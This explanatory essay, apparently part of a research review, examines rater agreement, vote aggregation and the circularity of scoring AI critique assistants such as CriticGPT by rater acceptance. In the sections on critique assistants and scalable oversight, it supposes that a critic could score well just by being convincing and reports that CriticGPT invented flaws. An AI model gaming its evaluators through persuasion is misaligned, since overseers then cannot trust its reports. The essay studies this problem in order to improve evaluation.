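Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that lay readers consistently preferred AI prose. For the prompted models, though, 44.0 per cent of 150 pairs is close enough to half that chance could explain it. The low kappas also suggest that the lay readers had little shared preference, while the writers clearly had one.

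Lay readers explained their choices by praising passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long, although Wallace is famous for long sentences. Writers discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the sentence structure, and quoted particular lines more often than lay readers did. Two writers who judged the same pair often pointed to the same feature. Agreement on reasons is better evidence of a shared perception than agreement on a choice, but these writers had similar training and may have learned to object to the same things.

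The writers' preference for human prose disappeared once the model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overly ornate phrases that had helped the writers recognize AI prose. Clichés are flaws in their own right, so the writers may simply have preferred better writing both times. But some of the original 82.7 per cent may also reflect a dislike of prose that sounded like a machine. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the fine-tuned comparison covered only one model and 30 of the imitated authors.

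*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a similar difference between experts and crowd workers. English teachers clearly preferred stories written by people to stories by GPT-2, an early language model, even when they rated the two sets separately. Crowd workers in an earlier study showed no such preference under those conditions.

If lay readers are the intended audience, it isn't obvious that expert writers should overrule them. A critique that calls a passage clichéd might be valid for a literary magazine but of no interest to most of the passage's readers. Researchers who use expert judgments as ground truth have already chosen the experts' standard over the lay readers'.

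### How researchers raise agreement

Detailed instructions can greatly increase agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who all judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their kappa was 0.20. The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition to guide them, and their kappa was 0.15. The third answered the same question as the second but had detailed guidelines, and their kappa was 0.78. Since the groups were random, the guidelines almost certainly caused the increase, probably by telling people what to count as hate speech rather than by making them better at perceiving hatred.

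In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the rules for classifying a set of political texts, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. They classified the texts themselves under both versions, and their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Having seen the texts before and knowing the thinking behind the new rules must have helped, but several language models given only the written rules also agreed with them much better under the new version. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule can raise agreement while reducing validity, for example by requiring raters to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear.

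Discussion raises agreement more directly than training does. The three students in *One Prompt To Rule Them All* discussed their scores until no two differed by more than 1 point on a five-point scale, so their final agreement is largely a product of the procedure. The same caution applies to the 95 per cent agreement that the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study reached on cases they had discussed.

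For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked five people with doctorates, one for each collection of texts, to score 20 samples. Candidates recruited online scored the same samples, and their scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert's on each of four qualities. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed. During the main study, Liu and colleagues calculated alpha after every 20 samples and sent reminders of the guidelines whenever it fell below 0.70. They excluded anyone whose correlation with the other raters dropped below 0.60.

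The final alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. Liu and colleagues calculated them after the exclusions, so the values show that the quality control worked as intended but are poor evidence that people in general agree about these summaries. The selection also depended heavily on a single expert's judgement for each collection. One collection contained legal texts in 24 languages, and its expert was allowed to use translation tools, so native speakers may have had to match the scores of someone who had read the text in translation.

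These steps could still have produced better labels, since many of the 620 rejected candidates may have been careless. It would help to know whether the rejected candidates ranked the summaries differently. Liu and colleagues found that people preferred human summaries to those of recent models for their information and accuracy, and this finding would be much stronger if the rejected candidates had shared that preference.

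Zhang and colleagues' data show how much excluding workers can increase agreement on its own. They used a statistical method to estimate each worker's competence from all the workers' answers, then kept only the workers who scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased alpha from 0.380 to 0.754. It also reduced the share of workers they kept from 19.2 to 7.6 per cent and left 12 of the 30 tasks with no rater.

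Excluding people for disagreeing is risky because the outlier may have noticed something the others missed. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something researchers should study. It is safer to exclude raters on other evidence. One of Zhang and colleagues' selected workers disagreed with the rest, and timings showed that this person often submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article. For *UniSumEval* (2024), crowd workers had to answer ten English comprehension questions correctly before they could rate summaries. That test selects for careful reading, whereas Liu and colleagues' test also selected for sharing the expert's preferences.

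### Learning to see a flaw and learning a convention

Training can raise agreement by teaching raters to notice flaws they used to miss, or by teaching them what the researchers count as a flaw. For example, a rater who overlooked the unexplained "farm" in the summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd* can learn to notice it, but a rater who thought it harmless can only learn that Goyal and colleagues count it as an error.

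Goyal and colleagues trained crowd workers with individual feedback and a full set of expert markings for one summary. They found that each worker had a different sense of how much context a reader needs, which suggests that the workers differed more in their standards than in their attention. This difference remained after the training, since the workers still agreed poorly about missing references.

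Raters need some convention about whether a summary may rely on common knowledge, and a label based on a clear convention is more useful than one based on seven private rules. But a critique that fails under that convention may still describe something that bothers readers.

Accuracy on planted errors would help separate the two kinds of learning if researchers also included sound passages. Training that only makes raters stricter will make them catch more errors but also reject more sound passages. Raters who have learned to recognize errors should catch more of them without rejecting more sound passages. Krishna and colleagues' freelancers show that some people can do this well, but they were already skilled when they joined the study, so their results are weak evidence of what training adds.

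Another test would be to have two teams train separate groups of raters, each with its own instructions, and then give both groups the same new texts. Agreement between the groups should be nearly as high as agreement within them if the raters have learned to see flaws, but high within the groups and lower between them if each group has learned its own team's conventions. Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of crowd workers from different sources, and the groups' ratings correlated, but both groups worked from the same instructions and so could have shared a convention.

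Researchers could also show the flaw to people with no training. If someone agrees that "the farm" is confusing as soon as a critique points it out, without hearing any rule, the trained raters were probably seeing something real. If people see no problem until they read the guidelines, the flaw depends on the guidelines. It would also help if raters marked the words that led to each judgement, as *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends. That study collected only labels for whole sentences, which were hard to evaluate because the researchers did not know what the raters had been looking at.

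## Turning several judgements into one label

Suppose two raters accept a critique and a third rejects it. To train a model or score a critique assistant, researchers usually have to combine the three verdicts into one label.

Most researchers take the majority label, the answer that most of the raters gave. They can also accept a critique only if every rater accepts it, or accept it if any rater does, as Goyal and colleagues did when they combined all three crowd workers' marks. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine decisions, majority voting works well when each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. Without an answer key, researchers can't check either condition directly. But they know how often their raters agree, and if they assume that errors are independent, they can use that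 rate to calculate how accurate the raters are.

### From agreement to accuracy

Let every critique be either valid or invalid, and let each rater give the right verdict with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when they are both right or both wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The equation has another solution, in which the raters are usually wrong, so we must also assume they are right more than half the time. Saunders and colleagues found agreement of about 75 per cent when raters compared critiques. If two raters agreed that often on yes-or-no verdicts, $p$ would be about 0.85.

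A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.62 + 0.32 = 0.94$$

So raters who disagree on a quarter of the critiques could still produce labels that are 94 per cent correct. Voting is attractive mainly because hiring two more raters is often easier than finding one who is right 94 per cent of the time.

The other voting rules trade one kind of mistake for another. The table assumes that raters recognize valid and invalid critiques equally well.

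| Accept a critique if | Valid critiques accepted | Invalid critiques accepted |
|---|---|---|
| a single rater accepts it | 85% | 15% |
| any of three raters accepts it | 99.7% | 38% |
| at least two of three accept it | 94% | 6% |
| all three accept it | 62% | 0.3% |

The best rule depends on whether raters mostly overlook flaws or raise false alarms, and on how many critiques are valid to begin with. If 90 out of 100 critiques are valid, a majority of three raters accepts about 85 of them and, on average, less than one invalid critique. Requiring unanimity would remove almost all of the invalid critiques that a majority accepts, but would also lose another 29 valid ones.

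### Shared errors

Now suppose that a fifth of the items mislead raters. On these items, each rater gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, still 0.85. The summary of the king's story could be such an item if few raters had heard of Minecraft. Two raters agree as often on a misleading item as on an ordinary one, because the probability that both are right has swapped with the probability that both are wrong. Agreement therefore stays at 75 per cent.

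A single rater's accuracy falls from about 85 per cent to 0.8 × 0.854 + 0.2 × 0.146, or about 71 per cent. The accuracy of a majority of three falls from about 94 per cent to 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058, or about 77 per cent.

| | Independent errors | A fifth of items mislead raters |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 75% | 75% |
| One rater is right | 85% | 71% |
| A majority of three is right | 94% | 77% |
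| A majority of five is right | 98% | 79% |
| A very large majority is right | nearly 100% | nearly 80% |
| Three raters are right when unanimous | 99.5% | 80% |

Adding voters makes a panel more likely to be right on ordinary items but more likely to be wrong on misleading ones, so no number of voters can raise accuracy above 80 per cent.

The votes alone cannot distinguish the two columns, because agreement does not reveal errors that raters share. Suppose that half the critiques are valid and that misleading items are equally common among valid and invalid ones. A valid critique that misleads raters then gets the same votes as an ordinary invalid one, and an invalid critique that misleads them gets the same votes as an ordinary valid one. Vote counts and kappas would therefore be the same on average in both columns, however many people voted. Stiennon and colleagues got a better match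 with researchers from three votes, but this could also happen in either column if the same items misled the researchers.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general theorem about this limit. As a panel grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that shared circumstances push the average voter's accuracy below one half. In the example, average accuracy falls below one half on a fifth of the items. Items that are merely hard are much less of a problem. If raters are right only 60 per cent of the time on an item, the majority of a panel of 101 would still be right about 98 per cent of the time.

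The same paper gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated panel is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies from item to item:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters and $\gamma$ is the correlation between two voters' errors. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 0.39, so even a thousand raters would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

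Unanimity is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the judges' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million items. This happened about once in 2,000 items with a correlation setting of 0.2, and about once in 66 with 0.5.

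Tests with answer keys show that language models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

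*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures shared error more directly, in a task where nine models judged how one sentence relates to another. The study estimated how often each model confused one answer with another, separately for easier and harder items. It then simulated panels of models that made the same kinds of error independently, and compared their accuracy with that of the real panel. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. This comparison requires known answers, which most critiques lack.

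Human raters may share fewer errors than language models, many of which learned from similar text, but they do share some. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, recall a project in which raters looking for names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, which raised their agreement.

### Discussion and adjudication

Researchers can also ask people to settle disagreements. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. Raters may discuss each disputed item until they agree, or another person may break the tie.

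A tie-breaker improves the labels only if that person is more accurate than the original raters. With the same accuracy and independent errors, the result is just a majority vote of three raters. Discussion works if raters tend to be persuaded by the better argument, but *The hybrid confirmation tree* warns that social influence can make their errors more correlated.

Both procedures leave out the items on which raters agree. Suppose two raters judge every critique and a perfect adjudicator settles the quarter on which they disagree. If the raters' errors were independent, 98 per cent of the final labels would be right. If a fifth of the items misled raters, only 84 per cent would be right, because the two raters would agree on the wrong answer for the other 16 per cent and nobody would recheck those items. An adjudicator who also checked a random sample of the agreed items could at least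 estimate how many are wrong.

Some researchers discard disputed items or put them in a separate collection, on the assumption that disagreement marks an item as too hard to be useful. This is harmful for critiques because it can exclude the subtle flaws that raters most need help with.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Voting gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. They were working on medical records, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient.

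In their model, each rater has one set of error rates for every true answer. For critiques, the model would estimate how often a rater rejects valid critiques and, separately, how often the same rater rejects invalid ones. It combines these rates with the overall share of valid critiques to give the probability of each possible label:

$$P(z \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_z \prod_j \theta_{j,z,y_j}$$

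Here $z$ is the true label, $\pi_z$ is how common that label is, and $\theta_{j,z,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the observed verdict $y_j$ when the true label is $z$.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with three raters, which applies to critiques as follows. Suppose 80 per cent of critiques are valid and the raters vote like this:

| | Rejects invalid critiques | Rejects valid critiques | Verdict on this critique |
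|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Reject |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Reject |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Accept |

If the critique is invalid, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.010. If it is valid, the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.077. The critique therefore has an 89 per cent probability of being valid, although the majority rejected it. Rejections by two raters who often reject good critiques are weak evidence against a critique, especially when most critiques are good.

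The raters' error rates are harder to obtain, because measuring them seems to require the true labels, and estimating the true labels requires the error rates. The usual solution is to start with a rough guess, such as the majority label, estimate each rater's error rates from it, use those rates to revise the labels, and repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

This has some advantages over voting. A rater who accepts 90 per cent of critiques whether or not they are valid has no effect on the result. A rater with a consistent bias can still be informative, because the model allows for the bias. Each label also comes with a probability. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowd workers' judgements of which meaning a word had in a sentence. For most sentences they got labels with a high estimated probability, even for words on which trained raters had agreed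 poorly, and at less than half the cost.

But a high estimated probability is only as trustworthy as the model's assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists them: each rater's behaviour stays constant, raters' errors are independent once the true label is known, and a rater's response depends on the item only through its true label. The last assumption is implausible for critiques, because it means that a given rater is as likely to misjudge a blatantly false critique as a subtly misleading one.

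In the example with misleading items, the model would estimate that every rater is right 85 per cent of the time. When three raters agreed, it would put the probability that they were right at 99.5 per cent, although the true figure is 80 per cent. The method can even be less accurate than a simple vote. If most raters share a mistake, the model will rate an expert who avoids it as unreliable and give that expert's verdicts less weight.

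### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

When raters give scores, some are stricter than others. A 5 from a strict rater and a 6 from a lenient one may describe equally good summaries. Specialists in educational testing have long corrected for this with statistical models of rater severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to scores that Stiennon and colleagues had published for summaries of news articles. The model is

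$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives summary $n$ a score of $k$ rather than the score just below it for quality $i$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is how good the summary is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on that quality, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. The last term, $\tau_{jk}$, describes how the rater uses the scale, such as whether they avoid very high and very low scores.

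A model can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the text only if different raters judge some of the same material. If only one person scored a batch of summaries and gave them low marks, no model could distinguish a harsh rater from bad summaries.

Fifteen trained raters produced 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. They scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

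T5, which had learned from summaries published with news articles, had the highest average score of the language models. After the correction, two models that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that harsh raters had lowered the leading model's scores.

The size of the change in ranking after the correction is surprising, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. A harsh rater should therefore have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate one model for all the sources. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so it is unclear whether their results can be ranked against each other. They call the work a proof of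 concept, and it is better evidence that raters differ in severity than that the new ranking is right.

This model estimates each rater's severity relative to the other raters. If all 15 overlooked the same missing fact, none of them would seem lenient, and the summary's score would stay too high.

### Items with several reasonable answers

Voting, adjudication and the accuracy model all assume that each item has one right answer. This is doubtful when a rater could reasonably give more than one answer, because the text lacks context or the instructions define a quality too loosely. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". A single rater can face it without disagreeing with anyone. In the wedding dress example, someone might think that "A misstates her worry" is valid on a strict reading of the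 summary and invalid on a generous one.

A form that offers only "valid" and "invalid" forces a rater who finds both answers reasonable to pick one, and the data don't record that the other also seemed reasonable. The table gives two critiques that would receive the same votes if such raters pick an answer at random.

| Share of raters who think | Critique 1 | Critique 2 |
|---|---|---|
| only "valid" is reasonable | 65% | 50% |
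| only "invalid" is reasonable | 35% | 20% |
| both are reasonable | 0% | 30% |
| Votes for "valid" on a forced choice | 65% | 65% |

Raters are sharply divided over critique 1. For critique 2, 80 per cent consider "valid" a reasonable answer, either because they think it is the only reasonable verdict or because they would accept either one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many such patterns can produce the same forced choices, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

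The loss matters when researchers use the labels to choose a language model as an automated judge, because a model may resolve the same uncertainty differently from a person. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models on 11 rating tasks, some of them from SummEval. The judge that best matched people's forced choices performed up to 31 per cent worse than the judge they chose by comparing all the answers that people and models considered reasonable.

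That figure shows how much harm is possible, not how much is typical. Guerdan and colleagues had no data on which answers people considered reasonable, so they simulated a range of possibilities based on the models' behaviour, which varied widely. When a model chose the unfavourable answer for fluency in SummEval, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the favourable one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

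They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or, where that is impractical, asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Selecting every reasonable answer takes raters more effort, but in the simulations, collecting the extra answers for only 100 items was nearly as effective. A third option does not necessarily make raters more consistent, as Bao and colleagues found with their "questionable" label.

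### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers can keep the whole distribution of votes instead of choosing one label. A majority label treats a critique that all five raters accepted the same as one that three accepted and two rejected, although the difference may be informative.

The best evidence that disagreement between annotators is informative comes from Nakamura and colleagues. Three doctoral students, who also wrote the paper, and 13 language models classified texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, two models picked at random would disagree on about 7.5 per cent of the texts on which the students were unanimous and 25 per cent of those on which they split. The figures for the other seven studies were similar, at 8.5 and 24 per cent. The 165 crowd workers also disagreed more about texts that divided the students.

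Different people and models tend to disagree about the same texts, which carelessness alone would not explain. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this pattern to ambiguity in the texts or the rules, but a text with one right answer that is hard to find could also divide everyone. In either case, a split vote is a useful sign that someone should look at the item again. Unanimity is less useful as a sign that the label is right, because models that learned from human writing may share human mistakes.

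Combining clear and disputed items can also make a model seem a better judge than it is. Elangovan and colleagues compared a model's answers with the majority label of five people, who had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across all items, the model agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with each other. But when all five people gave the same answer, the model gave a different one 11 per cent of the time. People's disagreement about the harder items had hidden these errors. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for unanimous and divided items. For matters of perception, such as readability, they recommend comparing the full spread of human scores with the model's.

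Defenders of a single label can reply that an editor eventually has to either change the sentence or leave it alone, and that a score of "60 per cent valid" gives a critique assistant little to learn from. They can also argue that many split votes are ordinary mistakes. If five raters are each right 85 per cent of the time, a clearly valid critique will still get a 3–2 vote in its favour about 14 per cent of the time. Kraus and Kroll, who favour keeping disagreement in subjective tasks, accept part of this argument. They reject the view that every rater's answer is equally valid, because inattention or unclear instructions cause some errors in any task.

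Small panels make the single label unreliable too. If 60 per cent of all suitable raters would accept a critique, a majority of a five-person panel will still reject it about 32 per cent of the time. Readers can at least see from the vote count that the result was close. Anyone who has the votes can also turn them into a single label later, with a threshold that suits the purpose, but nobody can recover the votes from the label. This seems a decisive reason to store every vote, though it doesn't settle how many raters to hire. With money for 3,000 judgements, researchers can have five people judge each of 600 critiques or one person judge each of 3,000.

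Kraus and Kroll argue that the choice should depend on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error. At the other extreme, they expect reasonable people to differ on judgements that draw on personal beliefs and experience, and they give "What is a good meeting summary?" as an example of a subjective question. Critiques fall all along this scale, so a single label suits some better than others.

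Forcing agreement on a subjective question can produce odd results. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters agreed, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Researchers who want an overall figure, such as the share of a model's critiques that are valid, can sometimes do without a label for every item. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the figure twice, first counting every ambiguous item as negative and then counting every one as positive. If 70 of 100 critiques are clearly valid, 20 are clearly invalid and 10 are ambiguous, then between 70 and 80 per cent are valid. The range shows how much the ambiguous items could change the figure, but in its basic form it assumes the other 90 labels are correct,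 so a mistake that every rater made could still put the true figure outside it.

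## The circularity of testing critique assistants on the raters they help

Researchers build critique assistants because raters overlook flaws, and then often ask similar raters whether the assistants' critiques are valid. The objection to this practice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters need critique assistants because they miss flaws.
2. Researchers score a critique by whether raters like these accept it.
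3. A rater who misses a flaw may also misjudge a claim about it.
4. So whether raters accept a critique depends partly on its correctness and partly on its persuasiveness.

The conclusion leaves open how serious the problem is. If raters nearly always recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, their acceptance of a critique is a good measure of its validity, and the circularity does little harm. If they often accept plausible but false critiques, an assistant could score well just by being convincing.

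Raters do miss flaws. Two of the three crowd workers did not flag the unexplained "farm" in the summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*. Reviewers of the same scientific paper mostly raised different points from one another, and other scientists accepted those points.

Researchers also let such raters score the critiques. Saunders and colleagues measured a critique's quality by whether raters called it helpful. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) also trained OpenAI's CriticGPT, which mainly critiques computer code, to win raters' approval. Raters ranked its critiques, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model ranked highly.

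The training method affects how much the circularity matters. Saunders and colleagues note that the earlier critic was unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written, because it only imitated raters' critiques. A critic trained to have its critiques accepted can learn anything raters reward, including a confident tone. CriticGPT was partly protected against this because people had inserted and described bugs in most of its training examples, which gave raters at least one real flaw to look for.

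### The assistance experiment

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each question had three summaries: one by a model, one that a person wrote honestly, and one that the same person wrote to mislead. Six raters, all new to the passage, each took one summary, three with help and three without.

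The assisted raters saw up to eight critiques written by the model. They could click a button to adopt one and then edit it. The model also estimated how likely a rater was to find each critique helpful, and the interface sorted the critiques by these estimates, which the raters could see.

Raters with help reported about 50 per cent more critiques than raters without it. They found fault with 78 per cent of the model-written summaries, compared with 54 per cent for the unassisted raters, and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3 per cent of the ones they adopted.

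An earlier version of the experiment varied the number of critiques on offer.

| Critiques by the model | Critiques the rater reported | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The numbers would rise if raters working alone had missed flaws, which is the natural interpretation, but also if raters accepted false or trivial critiques, since eight suggestions offer more chances to do so than four. Raters took no longer with eight suggestions than they did alone, perhaps because the suggestions saved them a search, or perhaps because they checked the suggestions superficially, so the times don't settle the matter. The lower ratings add little independent evidence, because a 7 meant a perfect answer and a rater who had just accepted a critique could hardly give a 7.

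The critic had also learned from the same pool of raters, using their critiques to learn what to write and their verdicts to learn to estimate helpfulness. The screen therefore showed the critiques that such raters usually accept first, along with the critic's estimate of how helpful they were. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make raters more careful. That is a fair description if the raters can recognise a flaw but sometimes overlook it, but greater care would not help with flaws that none of them recognise.

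A published example shows that scoring critiques by acceptance can also reward vagueness. A summary of Los Angeles's measures against the coronavirus mentioned a Navy hospital ship and ended by mentioning a rise in hate crimes. The model wrote eight critiques. The rater accepted three that complained of unnecessary information without saying which, and rejected one that called the ship irrelevant. These verdicts are reasonable, because the ship was treating patients while the hate crimes were not a measure against the virus. But the rater also accepted a critique that correctly singled out the last sentence, so the vague critiques scored as well as this one, although they would help much less in revising the summary.

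Saunders and colleagues list a lack of ground truth as their first limitation. They note that raters may trust the model too much, and that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. They add that raters "already make mistakes and will be increasingly unreliable for harder tasks". They are particularly concerned about flaws that raters miss systematically rather than through independent errors. Their separate test with planted flaws suggests that at least part of the increase was real.

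### Is a flaw easier to check than to find?

Defenders of acceptance can reply that raters can recognise a flaw they didn't find themselves. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security hole that nobody has discovered. Raters who judge a program on their own will call it safe, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn the same mistake. But if a critique points out the hole, a programmer may be able to confirm it. Acceptance would then be a better guide to the truth than the raters' unaided judgement. Similarly, a rater who skimmed the Minecraft story only has to look at its last line to check the critique.

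The reply is weaker when a critique doesn't point to anything that settles the question. McAleese and colleagues warn that raters may struggle to check obscure claims. Saunders and colleagues imagine a critique of an answer about how to solve climate change. The critique may raise a difficult economic question, which may require predicting the effects of climate change. The rater who checks such a critique faces much the same problem as the rater who judged the answer.

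There is some direct evidence that people judge better when they have critiques to work from. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than language models at answering questions, but when they criticised the models' previous output, they were more accurate than that output. On one set of mathematics questions, the model's own answers were right 46 per cent of the time. People were right 53 per cent of the time when they criticised those answers and 56 per cent when they criticised the model's critiques. This only modestly supports the reply, since people who judged critiques were still wrong in 44 per cent of cases. Their confidence also rose, from 2.19 to 3.63 in one comparison with a larger model, so raters may come to feel surer without becoming much more accurate.

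It matters even more whether people can reject a model's wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's output raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it had got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, which could be due to chance, and they adopted the model's wrong answer more than half the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters who saw a model's judgement together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model had got wrong. Showing raters two outputs with arguments for different judgements seemed to reduce this effect.

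*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging. It concerns requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. Reviewers with help from a model caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors. The gain alone is weak evidence that they could check the advice, because the model was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement, so they could have improved just by following it. Catching most of its mistakes is stronger evidence. The reviewers were checking separate requirements, which probably gave them something more definite to check than a complaint about a summary's emphasis.

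A rater who misses a flaw may often misjudge a claim about it. The risk seems lowest when a critique points to a particular line and highest when it depends on knowledge or reasoning the rater lacks.

### Scoring a critic that is always right

The earlier example shows how much harm the circularity could do. In that example, each rater is right 85 per cent of the time on most items but only 15 per cent of the time on a misleading fifth. Suppose two critics say whether each text has a certain flaw, and a critic's score is the share of its answers that match a rater's. The raters don't see the critics' answers.

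One critic is always right. It matches a rater only when the rater is also right, so it scores about 71 per cent. The other always gives the answer most raters would give, including the wrong answer on misleading items. It matches a rater 85 per cent of the time on every kind of item.

| | Critic that is always right | Critic that repeats the common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Score against one rater | 71% | 85% |
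| Score against a majority of three | 77% | 94% |
| Score against a majority of five | 79% | 98% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |

The worse critic scores higher in every comparison with raters, and its lead grows from 14 to 19 points as the panel gets larger, because a larger panel repeats the raters' shared mistakes more consistently.

Readers also can't tell from a low score why a critic disagrees with raters. Suppose a third critic gives the common answer on a random 80 per cent of items and the opposite answer on the rest. It also scores 71 per cent against one rater, the same as the critic that is always right, but its true accuracy is 68 per cent.

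Raters usually read a critique before they judge it, and a good critique may change their minds. The reply that checking is easier matters most here. Suppose that wrong critiques never persuade anyone, and that the two critics' correct critiques are equally persuasive. The critic that is always right would then outscore its rival only if it persuaded more than about 83 per cent of the raters who would otherwise have disagreed with it. The share of misleading items does not affect this threshold, but it does affect the size of the gap between the critics' scores. If one item in twenty were misleading, the critic that is always right would score 82 per cent without any persuasion, and its rival 85 per cent.

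These figures depend on the assumption that raters are as consistently wrong about misleading items as they are right about ordinary ones. Real items probably vary much more. But the example shows that high and low acceptance rates both need interpretation.

### Five unaided raters as ground truth

Saunders and colleagues ran into the same problem when they first tried to measure the benefit of assistance. They asked raters which of two answers was better, hoping to show that critiques made a single rater more accurate. For ground truth, they used the judgments of groups of five unassisted raters.

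The improvement was statistically significant with human-written critiques, but small and possibly noise with the model's critiques. Saunders and colleagues dropped the test because showing an effect would have taken much more effort and labelling, and they counted critiques instead.

Comparing a rater with a panel of five can expose careless mistakes, but it is a poor way to test an assistant that reveals flaws raters usually miss. Under the assumptions of the example, an unaided rater would match the majority of five others about 84 per cent of the time. A rater whose assistant made every judgement correct would match it only 79 per cent of the time, so the test would record perfect assistance as a loss of accuracy.

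The human critiques may have succeeded because they corrected raters' careless slips, or because they drew raters towards the opinion the panel already held. The weak result with the model's critiques is equally hard to interpret. Those critiques may have been unhelpful, or they may have corrected some mistakes that the raters shared with the panel, which would have counted against them.

### Second looks at "flawless" answers

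McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to look for flaws that raters had missed in ChatGPT's training data. They had it critique a large set of answers that one rater had called "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, CriticGPT's speciality. When a critique named a problem, raters reviewed the answer again with the critique.

In 24 per cent of these cases, raters decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater judged "flawless" answers similarly harshly only 6 per cent of the time.

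The first raters may have missed real problems that the critiques exposed, or the critiques may have persuaded raters to mark down sound answers. Both explanations predict more low ratings when raters see a critique. The raters did not accept every critique, since they declined to mark the answer down substantially in about three quarters of the cases. But some of the critiques were probably false. CriticGPT invented more problems in code than human critics did, and McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still quite high.

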